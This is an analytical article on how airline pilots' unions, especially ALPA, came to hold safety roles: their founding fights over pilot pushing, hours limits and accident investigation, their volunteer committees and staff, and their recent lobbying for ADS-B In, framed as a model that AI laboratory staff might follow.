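# Airline pilots' unions as public safety institutions, and whether AI laboratory staff could play a similar role

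## How airline safety is governed and who the pilots' unions are

Airline pilots' unions negotiate pay, schedules and working conditions for the pilots of particular airlines. In the United States and Canada they also do work that the employer or the government does in most industries. Their members help investigate crashes, sit on committees that review confidential reports of mistakes, and argue for safety rules before regulators and legislatures. The largest union is the Air Line Pilots Association, International (ALPA), which was founded in 1931 and has more than 80,000 members.

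How did unions that bargain for pilots come to hold recognized safety functions? Could technical staff at frontier AI laboratories (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models) build something similar? Both answers depend on how much of the pilots' influence comes from their unions and how much comes from the system around them, which includes a regulator, an independent investigator, personal licenses and an unusual career structure.

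### Who does what in US airline safety

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces the safety rules. It certifies aircraft designs, pilots and airlines, sends inspectors to check on them, and can fine an airline or ground it. It also runs air traffic control. To change a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones, so a union with technical staff can try to influence the rule by submitting detailed comments.

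The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is independent of the Department of Transportation and has no power to make rules. Its five members determine the probable cause of an accident and issue recommendations, many of them to the FAA. The department must respond in writing within 90 days, but it may decline to adopt them. Keeping the NTSB separate from the FAA makes sense because officials who approved an aircraft design are badly placed to judge whether the design contributed to a crash. The drawback is that a sound recommendation can go unadopted unless somebody keeps pressing for it.

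The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal with 193 member states, sets global standards for matters such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. ICAO does not police airlines. Each state writes the standards into its own law and is supposed to notify ICAO if it departs from one.

The airline is responsible for safe operation day to day. It needs an operating certificate from the FAA, which comes with a detailed list of approved aircraft, areas and procedures. It must fill certain management posts, including director of safety and chief pilot, and run a safety management system, which is a documented process for finding hazards and reducing risk. No rule requires it to have a pilots' union, and JetBlue, which began flying in 2000, had none until its pilots voted for ALPA in 2014. The unions' safety functions therefore depend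 on agreements with airlines and on the practices of the FAA and the NTSB.

### The pilot's legal position

Each airline pilot personally holds a license, which the FAA calls a certificate. Both pilots on a US passenger airliner need the highest grade, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flying. A captain also has to pass a medical examination every year, or every six months from the age of 40. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate, and the pilot can appeal to the NTSB and then to the federal courts. A pilot without a certificate cannot fly for any airline, so a pilot who obeys an order to break a rule risks much more than their current job. If a captain takes off in an unairworthy aircraft because a manager wanted the flight to leave, the FAA can act against the captain as well as the company.

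An airline captain has authority that few employees have. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may depart from the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. Before an airline flight leaves, the captain shares responsibility with a certificated dispatcher, and both must be satisfied that the crew can make the flight safely. A manager who disagrees with a captain's refusal to fly can look for another captain, and may try to discipline the first one afterwards. Local officers of the pilots' union ALPA represent pilots in disciplinary investigations as part of their ordinary duties (Perkinson 2026, *Tiered Responsibilities and Vast Resources*).

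Pilots hold this authority individually, but they can use it together. In *ALPA Returns to Chicago for 50th Board of Directors Meeting*, Perkinson describes an example that Duane Woerth, ALPA's president from 1999 to 2006, recalled at a union meeting in 2024. Controllers at busy airports were clearing aircraft to land and then stop short of an intersecting runway. Pilots had no formal guidance, practice differed between airports, and pilots would have to answer for any mishap. Woerth sent out a message, acting on directions from the union's 1998 board meeting, and he said pilots everywhere soon refused these clearances. He was speaking from memory to a friendly audience, and may have overstated how widely they refused. Still, the example shows that the captain's authority can let a union act without a strike, because each pilot is already entitled to decline a clearance.

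Seniority ties a pilot's career to one airline. Each airline lists its pilots in order of hire, and under the usual contract a pilot's place on the list determines which aircraft they fly, their base, their schedule, when they can be promoted to captain and how soon they would be laid off. Seniority does not transfer between airlines, so a captain who moves to a competitor after twenty years normally starts again as a first officer, or copilot, at the bottom of the new list and on first-year pay.

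Even holding union office can depend on a pilot's airline. Tyler Hawkins was a national officer of ALPA while a Frontier Airlines pilot and resigned the post when moving to United in 2023. Sean Creed of Spirit Airlines took over, then had to step down when Spirit closed permanently on May 2, 2026. Perkinson (2026), in *Executive Board Addresses Dues Return Offer, Dues Rate Reduction, and More*, reported that the union's Executive Board elected Hawkins, by then a United first officer, to the post again.

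This has mixed effects on safety. Pilots who cannot take their standing elsewhere have a strong reason to fix problems where they are, and a union can draw on the same volunteers for decades. But these pilots also have a lot to lose by antagonizing their employer, so protection against retaliation matters more to them than to someone who could easily leave. They also suffer badly if the airline fails, which gives them a stake in its finances.

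Finally, pilots share the danger of a crash with their passengers. Both pilots of Jazz Aviation Flight 8646 died in an accident at New York's LaGuardia Airport on March 22, 2026. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, told the Executive Board in May that the union rested on the belief that nobody else would stand up for pilots' lives. This shared danger is a good reason to expect pilots and passengers to agree on preventing crashes, but a weaker reason to expect them to agree on rules that mainly affect how many pilots an airline must employ.

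### ALPA

In April 2026, before Spirit closed, ALPA counted more than 80,000 pilots at 42 US and Canadian airlines (ALPA, *Hawaiian Airlines Pilots Union Elects Leadership Team*, 2026). The last exact total the union gave at a board meeting was 78,430, for October 1, 2024. Its members include the pilots of Delta, United, FedEx Express and JetBlue. More than 13,500 members fly for Canadian airlines, and ALPA (2026) says it represents more than 95 percent of Canada's professional pilots.

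ALPA works much like a federation of airline groups. Pilots at each base form a local council and elect representatives, commonly one for the captains and one for the first officers. The representatives from all of an airline's bases make up its Master Executive Council, which elects officers, appoints committees and handles bargaining. ALPA's web page *What We Do* says each airline's group has "considerable autonomy", and ALPA promises prospective members in a leaflet that nobody can make or change a contract without the airline council's approval. The local representatives also sit on the national Board of Directors, so those who vote on national safety policy have usually voted on a pay deal at their own airline too. The Board is the union's highest governing body. It had 225 delegates in 2024 and elects the four national officers.

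Safety work goes on at both levels. Jazz Aviation, a Canadian regional airline, has about 1,200 pilots, and its council maintains 18 standing committees, including ones on safety, grievances and negotiations, according to ALPA's *Jazz Aviation Pilots’ Union Elects Leadership for Upcoming Term* (2026). The national office in McLean, Virginia, employs more than 400 people to support elected leaders who still work as airline pilots, as Krieger (2026) describes in *The Strength Behind Your Union*. Krieger reports that over two years the staff supported negotiations for 14 new contracts worth more than $20 billion in total and trained nearly 1,500 pilot volunteers for the union's Air Safety Organization. Krieger is ALPA's general manager and was writing to reassure members, so the tone is promotional, but the figures give an idea of the scale of the staff's work. Few volunteer organizations could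 train that many people without paid staff.

ALPA's money comes from dues, which were 1.85 percent of a member's wages in 2026. In May the Executive Board backed a cut to 1.55 percent from 2027, and for the third year in a row the union offered to return part of its surplus, this time $53 million. Because it is funded by dues, ALPA can hire an engineer without an airline's permission or a government grant. Its income also rises with pilots' pay.

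ALPA is open about having two purposes, promoting safety and representing pilots. The mission statement in its *What We Do*, which the Board of Directors adopted in 1992, begins with promoting aviation safety, goes on to collective bargaining and ends with defending pilots' "rights and privileges". ALPA also promises "unbiased, fact-based evaluation" of safety issues on that page, a promise that is hard to keep for an organization that also has to serve its members' interests. The two purposes also share leaders. In 2026 the first vice president, Wendy Morse, was both national safety coordinator and treasurer of ALPA-PAC, the union's political action committee.

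On October 28, 2026, the board re-elected Ambrosi, a Delta captain, to a second four-year term as president. It chose Doug Grant of Hawaiian Airlines as first vice president, Hawkins as vice president for administration and secretary, and Wes Clapper of JetBlue as vice president for finance and treasurer, all for terms starting on January 1, 2027. *ALPA Elects National Leadership* (Vasile, 2026) quotes Ambrosi on why the union's bargaining and safety work belong together: "Strong contracts protect our ability to speak up when we see something wrong." Contracts plausibly do protect pilots from retaliation, but that doesn't settle whether the union speaks up as readily when safety and pay conflict. For the new term, ALPA wants to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every airliner and to have all commercial aircraft carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions broadcast by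 nearby aircraft. Keeping two pilots preserves jobs as well as a safeguard, while the equipment has no obvious link to employment.

### The independent unions

Three large groups of US pilots have their own unions. The Allied Pilots Association represents about 16,000 American Airlines pilots and calls itself the largest independent pilots' union in the world. The Southwest Airlines Pilots Association represents Southwest's pilots. The Independent Pilots Association, founded in 1990, has a little over 3,000 members, who fly for the parcel company UPS.

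This separation is possible because federal law has pilots choose a union airline by airline. The National Mediation Board, the agency that decides who represents airline and railroad workers, treats all the pilots of one carrier as a single unit, so they must have the same union or none. Mergers reopen the choice of union. The board's *Findings Upon Investigation* (2014) dealt with the Allied Pilots Association's application to represent flight crews at American after its merger with US Airways, whose pilots had a different union. The board's *Findings Upon Investigation* (2025) dealt with a similar application from ALPA concerning Alaska and Hawaiian.

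The other reasons are history and self-government. Pilots at American broke away from ALPA in 1963 to form the Allied Pilots Association, and ALPA expelled the five founders for life. A union confined to one airline controls its own dues and decisions, and it need not balance its members' wishes against those of pilots at a competitor. But it lacks the scale of a larger union, and some at American think that disadvantage is too great. A majority of members voted in early 2025 to explore joining ALPA, according to AirlineGeeks' *American Pilots Make Another Move Toward ALPA Merger* (2025). The Daily Caller News Foundation reported in mid-2026 that the union's board had since split evenly on the question, leaving the proposal short of the votes needed to dissolve the union.

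Independent unions also do safety work. The Allied Pilots Association says it spends more than 20 percent of its dues income on supporting aviation safety. That category is broad and the figure is the union's own, but it is at least evidence that a single-airline union can treat safety as a major expense. Independent unions also cooperate with ALPA. Negotiators from the American and Southwest unions joined its bargaining roundtable in September 2025 (Perkinson, 2025, *Pilot Negotiators, Elected Leaders Compare Notes at Industry Bargaining Roundtable*).

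### Two labor laws

The Railway Labor Act governs airline labor relations in the United States. Congress passed it for the railroads in 1926 and extended it to airlines in 1936. It forbids work stoppages over a new contract until a long bargaining procedure has ended, and it sets no deadline for the talks. Pilots at FedEx Express needed five years to reach a tentative agreement, according to ALPA's *Air Line Pilot Magazine May 2026* (2026). The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs most other private employment, including that of the AI laboratories' US staff. A separate agency administers it, and it gives workers more freedom to strike. The Railway Labor Act covers "subordinate officials" as well as ordinary employees, so a captain who commands a crew can belong to the union and lead it. The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect supervisors, which could exclude some of the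 senior researchers who direct other people's work at an AI laboratory.

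## The founding of the Air Line Pilots Association and its first safety demands

Neither of these labor laws covered airline pilots when they began to organize. Many of the first airline pilots had flown the mail, either for the Post Office or for the private contractors who took over its routes in the late 1920s, and many died doing it. In *Flying the Line*, the historian George Hopkins (1982) gives a Post Office pilot of 1918 a one in four chance of living until 1926. Of the 24 pilots he counts as ALPA's founding organizers, six were alive fifty years later, and nearly all of the others had died in crashes.

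ALPA published Hopkins's book, which the union's communications director first suggested. Hopkins says nobody at the union interfered with his interpretation, and he does report much that reflects badly on ALPA. He relied heavily on interviews with elderly pilots, so the book is better on motives than on dates.

### Pilot pushing and pay cuts

Pilots called it "pilot pushing" when a manager forced them to fly against their own judgment, usually in bad weather and under threat of dismissal. Airlines had to compete with railroads, which ran on schedule, and managers tended to see pilots who often canceled flights as slackers.

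The practice was older than the airlines. In July 1919, 15 Post Office planes crashed during two weeks of fog, and two pilots died. The pilots on the eastern routes agreed that if one of them refused to fly, all would. On July 22 Leon Smith refused to take off from a field near New York where visibility was about 100 yards. A supervisor who was not a pilot fired Smith, then fired the reserve pilot, who also refused, and a four-day strike began. The pilots also wanted turn indicators, which help a pilot keep control in cloud and cost about $75 each. Otto Praeger, who ran the airmail, had told them to steer by compass.

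The strikers won some of their demands. The Post Office agreed to buy turn indicators, and Praeger promised to hire pilots as field managers, who would go up themselves to show that the weather was flyable when that was in dispute. He also gave the pilots a small raise, though they had not struck over pay, but he never rehired Smith.

A pilot who refused a trip on his own achieved little, because the manager could offer it to somebody else. Some airlines paid cash bonuses for flying in marginal weather. James Belding of United told Hopkins about a senior pilot who would get through because he knew the route. The next man, who knew it less well, then felt he had to go too, "and we picked a bunch of them up off the top of hills." In 1928 David Behncke, who would lead ALPA for its first two decades, urged an earlier pilots' club to adopt the slogan "Don't overfly a brother pilot!", meaning that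 pilots should back a colleague who turned a flight down. The club had few working airline pilots, and the campaign failed.

The managers' position also had some merit. Hopkins concedes that some pilots were slow to learn instrument flying and kept to the older method of following landmarks at low altitude, which could be more dangerous than climbing into cloud.

The airlines then cut pilots' pay. The Post Office had paid its pilots a base salary plus a rate per mile, with more for night flying and dangerous terrain. They earned an average of $6,750 in 1925, according to *David L. Behncke, The Airline Pilots, and the New Deal* (Cohen, 2000). The contractors kept this formula at first, but between 1931 and 1933 one airline after another dropped it, mostly because of the Depression. Some moved to hourly pay, under which pilots would have earned less for the same route as aircraft got faster.

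*The Landing*, a 2016 anniversary article in ALPA's magazine, Air Line Pilot, attributes the union's founding to hazardous conditions and pilot pushing, and does not mention the pay cuts. Hopkins, however, writes that the pay issue clearly underlay the union's creation, and calls its safety achievements "something of a by-product". The Reuther Library at Wayne State University, which holds the union's papers, also gives an economic explanation in *Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA)*, citing the Depression and longer hours for less pay. Hopkins's account is more believable, particularly because the union published it. But long hours and the threat of dismissal were both economic and safety grievances.

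### Chicago, July 1931

Behncke was a United pilot and former barnstormer. In 1930 he met five other pilots at a Chicago hotel to plan a union, and by June 1931 he was collecting signed, undated letters of resignation from his colleagues at United. He planned to submit them if the company cut pay or fired an organizer. The pilots who came to hear the plan were so afraid of being discovered that they stuffed the keyholes with toilet paper. United's managers, taken by surprise, promised to consult the pilots before changing their pay.

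On July 27, 1931, the organizers founded ALPA at the Morrison Hotel in Chicago. They called themselves Key Men and used code names such as "Mr. A". Hopkins counts 24 of them, while Cohen counts 13, including Behncke. The founders set dues and adopted "Schedule with Safety" as the official motto, according to People's World's *Today in labor history*. They also approved joining the American Federation of Labor, the main national federation of craft unions, but at first kept this from the other members, some of whom saw themselves as professionals who didn't need organized labor.

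Within six months ALPA had 450 members, about 65 percent of those eligible by Cohen's figures. Joining put pilots' jobs at risk. United's mail division fired "Mr. A", Byron Warner, soon after the meeting. Of the first three national officers, Homer Cole lost his job at Northwest, John Huber resigned from American in 1935 after a series of sudden transfers, and United fired Behncke in December 1933. The National Labor Board, a new federal body for settling disputes, had only moral authority, but it ordered United to reinstate Behncke with back pay, Time magazine reported.

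### The Century strike

ALPA's first strike was in February 1932, at Century, a small Chicago airline. Its owner, the car manufacturer E. L. Cord, had no airmail contract and hoped to win one by showing Congress that he could carry mail for about half the usual price. He planned to cut his pilots' pay from $350 a month plus hourly pay to a flat $150. When they objected, armed guards met each pilot at the airport and led him to a company official. All of the pilots refused to sign the form the official presented, which combined a resignation with an application for their old jobs at the lower rate.

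Cord advertised for replacements and resumed daylight flights within a week. ALPA charged every member $25 a month to support the strikers and raised nearly $5,000 in the first month, which was very little compared with Cord's fortune. The strikers told their story on a labor radio station and took turns flying a rented plane alongside Century's planes as they arrived. But their best hope was Congress, which could deny Cord his contract.

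Fiorello LaGuardia, a New York congressman and a friend of Behncke's, asked the House how travelers would get trustworthy pilots for less than a union truck driver earned. Cord sent every member of Congress a pamphlet alleging that "Reds" had infiltrated the union. LaGuardia responded by introducing strikers in the gallery and saying that more than half of the pilots were veterans. Soon afterward, a Century plane crashed in St. Louis while replacement pilots were practicing night landings. Passengers stayed away, and Cord closed the airline in April.

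LaGuardia had turned a wage dispute into a question of passenger safety, and the crash seemed to prove him right, although one training accident is poor evidence that low pay produces bad pilots. Hopkins calls the outcome a victory for ALPA, but the strikers did not get their jobs back, and Behncke needed until 1936 to place them all elsewhere. Meanwhile, the union's newspaper printed the replacements' names in bold type so that other pilots would shun them. Cord exchanged his other airline for 140,000 shares in American's parent company and controlled that company within a year, but he had lost his chance of a mail contract under the Century name. Behncke concluded that ALPA should seek protection from Congress before it sought contracts with employers.

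### The 85-hour limit

In 1931 the Commerce Department, which then regulated aviation, capped pilots' flying at 110 hours a month. James Roe, a TWA pilot, flew every day in June 1932 and reached the cap on June 30. Behncke wanted the cap lowered to 85 hours.

In August 1933 the airlines proposed a code of wages and hours under the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that oversaw such codes for each industry. Hopkins says the draft allowed 140 hours a month, while Cohen, who cites the printed text, says 110. On LaGuardia's advice, ALPA asked to stay out of the code, partly because the Commerce Department already regulated pilots' hours for safety. After it succeeded, the five biggest airlines announced a new hourly pay scale, and ALPA threatened a national strike. Behncke later admitted that the union had enough money for about five days.

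The National Labor Board took over the dispute and heard it on October 4, 1933. It appointed Behncke to a committee with the president of American Airways and a New York judge, Bernard Shientag, who worked out a compromise. Pilots would receive base pay, an hourly rate that rose with the speed of the aircraft, a mileage supplement and extra pay for hazardous terrain. They would fly no more than 85 hours a month.

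The limit dates from 1934, although some accounts give 1933. The hearing took place in 1933, and Hopkins writes that the board's staff presented a pay scale that December. But the board issued its ruling, Decision 83, on May 10, 1934, according to its records as cited by Cohen. The ruling gained legal force through the Air Mail Act, which the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates to June 12, 1934.

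The shorter hours in that ruling meant less tired pilots and also more jobs, because an airline needed more pilots to fly the same schedule. The ruling also linked pay to speed, so pilots could accept shorter hours without losing income as aircraft improved. Cohen, in a detailed account, mentions no fatigue study behind the 85-hour limit, and pilots did not treat it as a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe flying. In March 1942 they voted to fly up to 100 hours to free colleagues for military service (International News Service, *Air-line Pilots Voluntarily Vote To Increase Flying Hours*, 1942).

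Congress acted in 1934 largely because of a scandal. In February, President Franklin Roosevelt canceled the airmail contracts after a Senate inquiry found collusion in how the previous administration had awarded them. He ordered the Army to fly the mail, which led to twelve deaths in eleven weeks, according to Time's *Transport*. Famous aviators such as Charles Lindbergh attacked the president. Behncke publicly supported Roosevelt, even though nearly a third of ALPA's members were out of work by early March. Privately, he urged that the established airlines get another chance. In a message to Congress, Roosevelt then described the occupation of flying as "a hazardous one" and asked for a law setting pilots' maximum hours and minimum pay.

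ALPA's *Celebrating 85 Years* credits the union's lobbying with having "compelled" Roosevelt to do this, which overstates the union's influence. Cohen agrees that the lobbying was skillful, but also gives weight to the outcry over the Army deaths and to the airlines' weak position after the scandal. Even in 1938, ALPA had only about 1,000 members. The law also still had to be enforced, since no airline applied Decision 83 in the first 30 days, and two or three were still violating it after Congress had adopted it.

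The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 kept Decision 83 in force. The airlines' trade association objected that pilots had since gained the right to bargain collectively and no longer needed a wage set by law. This was a reasonable objection to the pay formula but a much weaker one to the limit on hours. Behncke answered that protecting pilots served airline safety and national defense. Cohen thinks Behncke made few substantive arguments and succeeded largely by appealing to lawmakers' admiration for flyers.

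### The demand for an independent investigator

On the night of December 21, 1934, Behncke was flying a regular United trip out of Chicago when both engines stopped, though every instrument read normal. He came down in treetops. He was the only person hurt, and afterward he walked with a limp and a heavy cane. In a 1937 magazine article, he wrote that the official cause would have been "pilot error" if he and his copilot had died.

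At the time, the Commerce Department investigated accidents, but it also maintained the airways and wrote the flying rules. The separation of the NTSB from the FAA now prevents that overlap. Officials moved back and forth between the department and the airlines, and the department had kept ALPA out of investigations on the ground that the union was not an interested party. The department did have a conflict of interest, and Behncke wanted a separate agency to investigate accidents. He also argued that only pilots could speak for safety because only they had the same interests as passengers. That goes too far, since pilots have their own reason to prefer one finding over another.

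Two more accidents helped him. A TWA crash in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting and led to a Senate investigation. Then in December 1936 a Northwest plane carrying Christmas mail crashed in Idaho, killing the pilot, Joe Livermore, and his copilot, Art Haid. Livermore's widow, Lorna, swore in a statement that five days before the crash a manager had told her husband by telephone to bring a flight through bad weather or resign.

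Behncke used the widow's statement at a public hearing in February 1937. He said the department had blamed pilot error for 16 of the last 27 airline crashes and was doing nothing about pilot pushing. Airline executives denied the practice, and Eddie Rickenbacker of Eastern demanded proof. Behncke had an official read out parts of the statement. He then stopped pressing the point and told the hearing that the companies had "seen the error of their ways". Hopkins interprets this as ALPA offering to drop the matter if the airlines accepted an independent board.

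The case was weaker than Behncke made it look. Northwest copilots had complained to ALPA about Livermore, who avoided flying on instruments, and several had refused to fly with him. ALPA also declined to help his widow, Lorna, sue the airline. She sued without the union and won $37,500 in January 1939. *Accident Investigation* (Freeze, 2021), the union's own account, says the crash gave Behncke a platform but doesn't mention the copilots' complaints or ALPA's refusal to help Lorna Livermore.

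The 1938 act gave Behncke the board he wanted. It set up a Civil Aeronautics Authority to regulate airlines and, alongside it, a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Time reported that Roosevelt appointed two licensed transport pilots to the board. One was Tom Hardin, an American Airlines pilot and first vice president of ALPA, which the department had recently shut out of investigations.

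The arrangement lasted less than two years. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* notes that the agencies' responsibilities had overlapped from the start. Roosevelt had also never been keen on an independent authority, and he abolished the Air Safety Board in a reorganization that took effect on June 30, 1940. ALPA's published histories are unreliable on the timing. Freeze says the board was independent for 14 months, but the actual figure was about 22. The union's history page says the campaign for such a board began in the 1940s, but Behncke had already won one by then.

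Many in the industry thought the change dangerous. Time's *Transport* report on the 1940–41 flying season said the airlines had gone a record 15 months without an accident under the old system and had suffered four fatal ones since. Four crashes are too few to show that abolishing the board caused them, and losing an investigator would probably take longer than a few months to affect safety. A better argument against the change was that it brought back part of the old conflict of interest. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the new Civil Aeronautics Board both investigated accidents and wrote the safety rules. Congress did not create the NTSB until 1966.

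## The union's volunteer safety committees and engineering staff

Behncke won the 85-hour limit and the Air Safety Board mainly through politics and publicity. ALPA built up technical expertise more slowly. According to ALPA's own 80th-anniversary history, its board created the union's first technical committee, the Airworthiness and Performance Committee, in 1939. At the same meeting, the board called for at least three pilots on every aircraft over 25,000 pounds and a fourth on flights longer than 1,500 miles. The board was worried about fatigue, but larger crews would also have meant more jobs.

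The union traces its present safety structure to a 1951 reorganization. By 1954 it had an Engineering and Air Safety Department, whose staff appear in a photograph at the Reuther Library. According to the library's *ALPA Governing Bodies*, the union's Executive Committee dealt with engineering and air safety in those years, along with contracts, mergers and insurance.

In 2011 ALPA combined its work on safety, security and pilot assistance in an Air Safety Organization, led by a national safety coordinator who is usually the union's first vice president. In 2017 the union added a fourth branch for the jumpseat, the spare cockpit seat that off-duty pilots use to travel, according to ALPA's *A History of Achievement* (2021). Jumpseat access raises security questions, but it is also a valuable perk for pilots who live far from their base. The jumpseat chair also advises the union's bargaining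 committee, according to ALPA's directory of the organization.

### Volunteers and staff

Most of the people in the Air Safety Organization are line pilots, who fly an airline's regular trips. Each airline's pilots have a safety chair, and these chairs meet in a national Safety Council. There are also national technical groups that specialize by subject. The aircraft design group helps develop and test new systems, and the airport group takes pilots' complaints about particular airports to the authorities that run them. Other groups cover air traffic control, accident analysis and human factors (the study of how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they operate equipment). The union also has specialists in dangerous goods. *The Safety, Training, and Human Factors Loop* (Francis, 2026) reports that at a meeting of 84 volunteers in February 2026, a FedEx Express captain and an FAA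 test engineer reviewed the risk of lithium battery fires.

Salaried engineers and safety specialists support the volunteers. According to an ALPA job advertisement, a staff engineer maintains contacts with government agencies, drafts the union's responses when governments ask for comments, and helps the pilots who represent ALPA on outside committees. Line pilots can tell an agency how crews use a procedure in practice, and engineers can put that information in a form regulators can use.

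ALPA's published figures for its volunteers vary. Its *Air Safety Organization* page lists more than 450, while *What We Do* lists more than 600 on local and national safety and security committees. Both figures are well below the nearly 1,500 volunteers the staff trained over two years. Some of the difference probably comes from airline-level volunteers and people who left after training.

ALPA's safety staff is small. In its federal tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the union reported 399 employees and "more than two dozen" professionals supporting safety work, or roughly one employee in fifteen.

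### Flight pay loss

Airlines pay pilots mainly for the trips they fly, so a pilot who misses a trip for a safety meeting would normally lose pay. The union covers the lost pay from dues, under an arrangement called flight pay loss. Until 2019, ALPA's national committees had funds to do this only for the chair and vice chair. The Executive Board then extended it to all national committee volunteers, according to Genovese's *Pilots Succeed Together*.

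In 2024, ALPA took in $355.2 million in dues and spent $281.5 million, including $99.2 million on flight pay loss. It spent almost exactly the same amount on pay and benefits for its entire staff. The $99.2 million covers negotiators and other volunteers as well as those who work on safety. The safety chair prepares an annual safety budget, but ALPA left the space for safety spending on its tax return blank, as unions are allowed to do.

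### From a pilot's concern to a rule

A pilot who keeps running into the same hazard can take it to the safety chair at their airline, who can then find out whether other airlines have the same problem. At the February 2026 meeting, Steve Jangelis, the Delta captain who heads ALPA's aviation safety group, asked the volunteers to tell him the biggest problem at each of their airlines. If a concern is widespread, a technical group and the staff engineers can work out a position, which the union sometimes publishes as a white paper.

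The next step is often an FAA advisory committee. The FAA has a standing Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee and sets up temporary committees on single subjects. Airlines, manufacturers and unions send representatives, who recommend what a rule should contain before the FAA publishes a proposal. Being on the committee lets the union influence a draft while it is still easy to change. In 2018, ALPA co-chaired a working group on loadmasters, the people who supervise the loading of cargo. The group recommended that the FAA require airlines carrying special cargo to have an approved program with specific training.

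The FAA can reject such advice, and others can change a rule later. ALPA co-chaired the committee on pilot fatigue, but the White House budget office removed cargo pilots from the final rule.

When the FAA doesn't act, the union can turn to Congress. Its officers testify at hearings, and its members write to their representatives. By ALPA's own count, a 2018 aviation law contained at least 25 changes the union had asked for, though Congress might have made some of them anyway.

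### The campaign for ADS-B In

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. ALPA has since campaigned for a law requiring ADS-B In receivers, which show pilots the traffic around them.

Aircraft in crowded airspace already had to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not a receiver. The NTSB has recommended requiring a receiver since 2008, though the FAA has not done so, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

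The NTSB estimated that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before (Walsh, 2026, *ALPA Renews Push for ADS-B In Mandate at Annual Safety Forum*). The Army helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out, so a receiver on the jet would have depended on ground stations, which can relay radar positions for aircraft that aren't broadcasting.

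Airliners already have a collision-avoidance system that can issue instructions to climb or descend, but not at low altitude, where a sudden descent could itself be dangerous. ALPA argues that ADS-B In would fill this gap (Ryan, 2026, *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*).

The Senate and the House passed competing bills. ALPA supported the Senate's ROTOR Act and opposed a provision in the House's ALERT Act that would have let operators use portable receivers. The union wants the equipment built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts. A technical staff is useful for details like this, since a pilot landing at night may not be looking at a tablet. But ALPA can prefer the built-in version more easily than an airline can, because the airline would have to pay for it.

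On November 17, 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft equipped with ADS-B Out, but the rules for military aircraft remained unsettled, according to Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026). ALPA welcomed the deal and asked Congress to cover military aircraft too. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee, expected a law by the end of the year. On November 23, the flight attendants' union was still calling on Congress to pass one, in Aero Crew News' *For the Families of 5342 and All of Us Making Aviation Fly* (2026).

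ALPA has had a lot of help. Relatives of the victims organized the Capitol event where senators announced the agreement (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). The NTSB made the original recommendation and estimated how much warning the crews could have had. It had been making that recommendation for more than 16 years before the collision, so the deaths probably did more than any organization's lobbying to make Congress act.

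### How much credit the union deserves

In *A History of Achievement*, ALPA says its pilots have been "at the forefront of every significant improvement" in safety and security since the union's founding. The union's *What We Do* page says more mildly that it has been "a part of nearly every significant safety improvement". That may well be true, but it shows little, because an organization that comments on most safety rules will have had some part in most improvements.

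Ground-proximity warning devices alert pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Air Line Pilot attributes the requirement to carry them to years of ALPA lobbying, though Don Bateman, an engineer at an equipment manufacturer, led their development. In December 1974, the FAA ordered airlines to install them, within weeks of TWA Flight 514 hitting a mountain in Virginia and killing 92 people. The lobbying may have helped, but the timing suggests that the crash was decisive.

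Collision-avoidance systems have a similar history. Government-funded researchers and manufacturers spent years developing them, and Congress required them on large airliners in 1987, the year after a midair collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

The union's claim is stronger where one of its volunteers worked on a problem for a long time. ALPA's *Our History* credits Vic Hewes, a Delta captain, with leading decades of work that produced better emergency evacuation rules in the 1960s. This is also the union's own account, but it is more convincing than the general claim because it names a person and a particular set of rules. Accidents tend to get attention for a few months or years. A committee can keep working on a proposal between accidents and have the details ready when lawmakers become interested.

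ALPA has also opposed some safety proposals. In 2018 it argued before a Canadian Senate committee against recommendations from Canada's accident investigators on image recorders in aircraft. There may be good reasons to worry about how employers would use cockpit video, but this opposition makes it hard to describe the union as leading every safety advance.

### Weak points

Volunteers come and go, so ALPA has to keep training new ones. Its introductory safety course in November 2025 drew 57 members from 18 airlines' pilot groups (Francis, 2026, *Training the Next Generation of ASO Volunteers*). More than half of the union's groups sent nobody. Some volunteers stay for decades. According to Freeze, Eastern Airlines captain Don McClure served ALPA for 52 years, first as a volunteer investigator and, after retirement, in the engineering department. But an airline's failure can put several experienced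 people's roles in doubt at once. In February 2026, Spirit pilots chaired both the Training Council and the group on safety management systems, and Spirit closed less than three months later.

Permanent staff provide some continuity, but when Krieger wrote in early 2026, 43 percent of them had joined within the previous five years. Funding is another risk because dues depend on wages. Genovese recalls that the union had a limited budget when the airlines were struggling a decade earlier.

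Even with flight pay loss, the airline still has to release the pilot, and an airline that is short of crews has a reason to refuse. At United, volunteers have to submit their union days before the airline builds the next month's schedule, according to an anonymous contributor to the online forum thread *Questions about ALPA volunteer pay*. If that is right, the system suits planned meetings much better than urgent work.

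Large airlines also have more people to offer. ALPA's top size category is for groups with at least 4,000 active members or $10 million a year in dues (ALPA (2024)), while Jazz has about 1,200 pilots. Ten pilots briefed the February 2026 meeting on technical subjects such as fatigue, air traffic control and aircraft design. Nine flew for large US airlines and one for Cargojet, a Canadian cargo carrier. None came from a US regional airline, although the crew that died in the Washington collision flew for one. Smaller groups can still take part. The Safety Council elected a pilot from the cargo airline Kalitta Air as its vice chair at that meeting, and every group can use the national staff.

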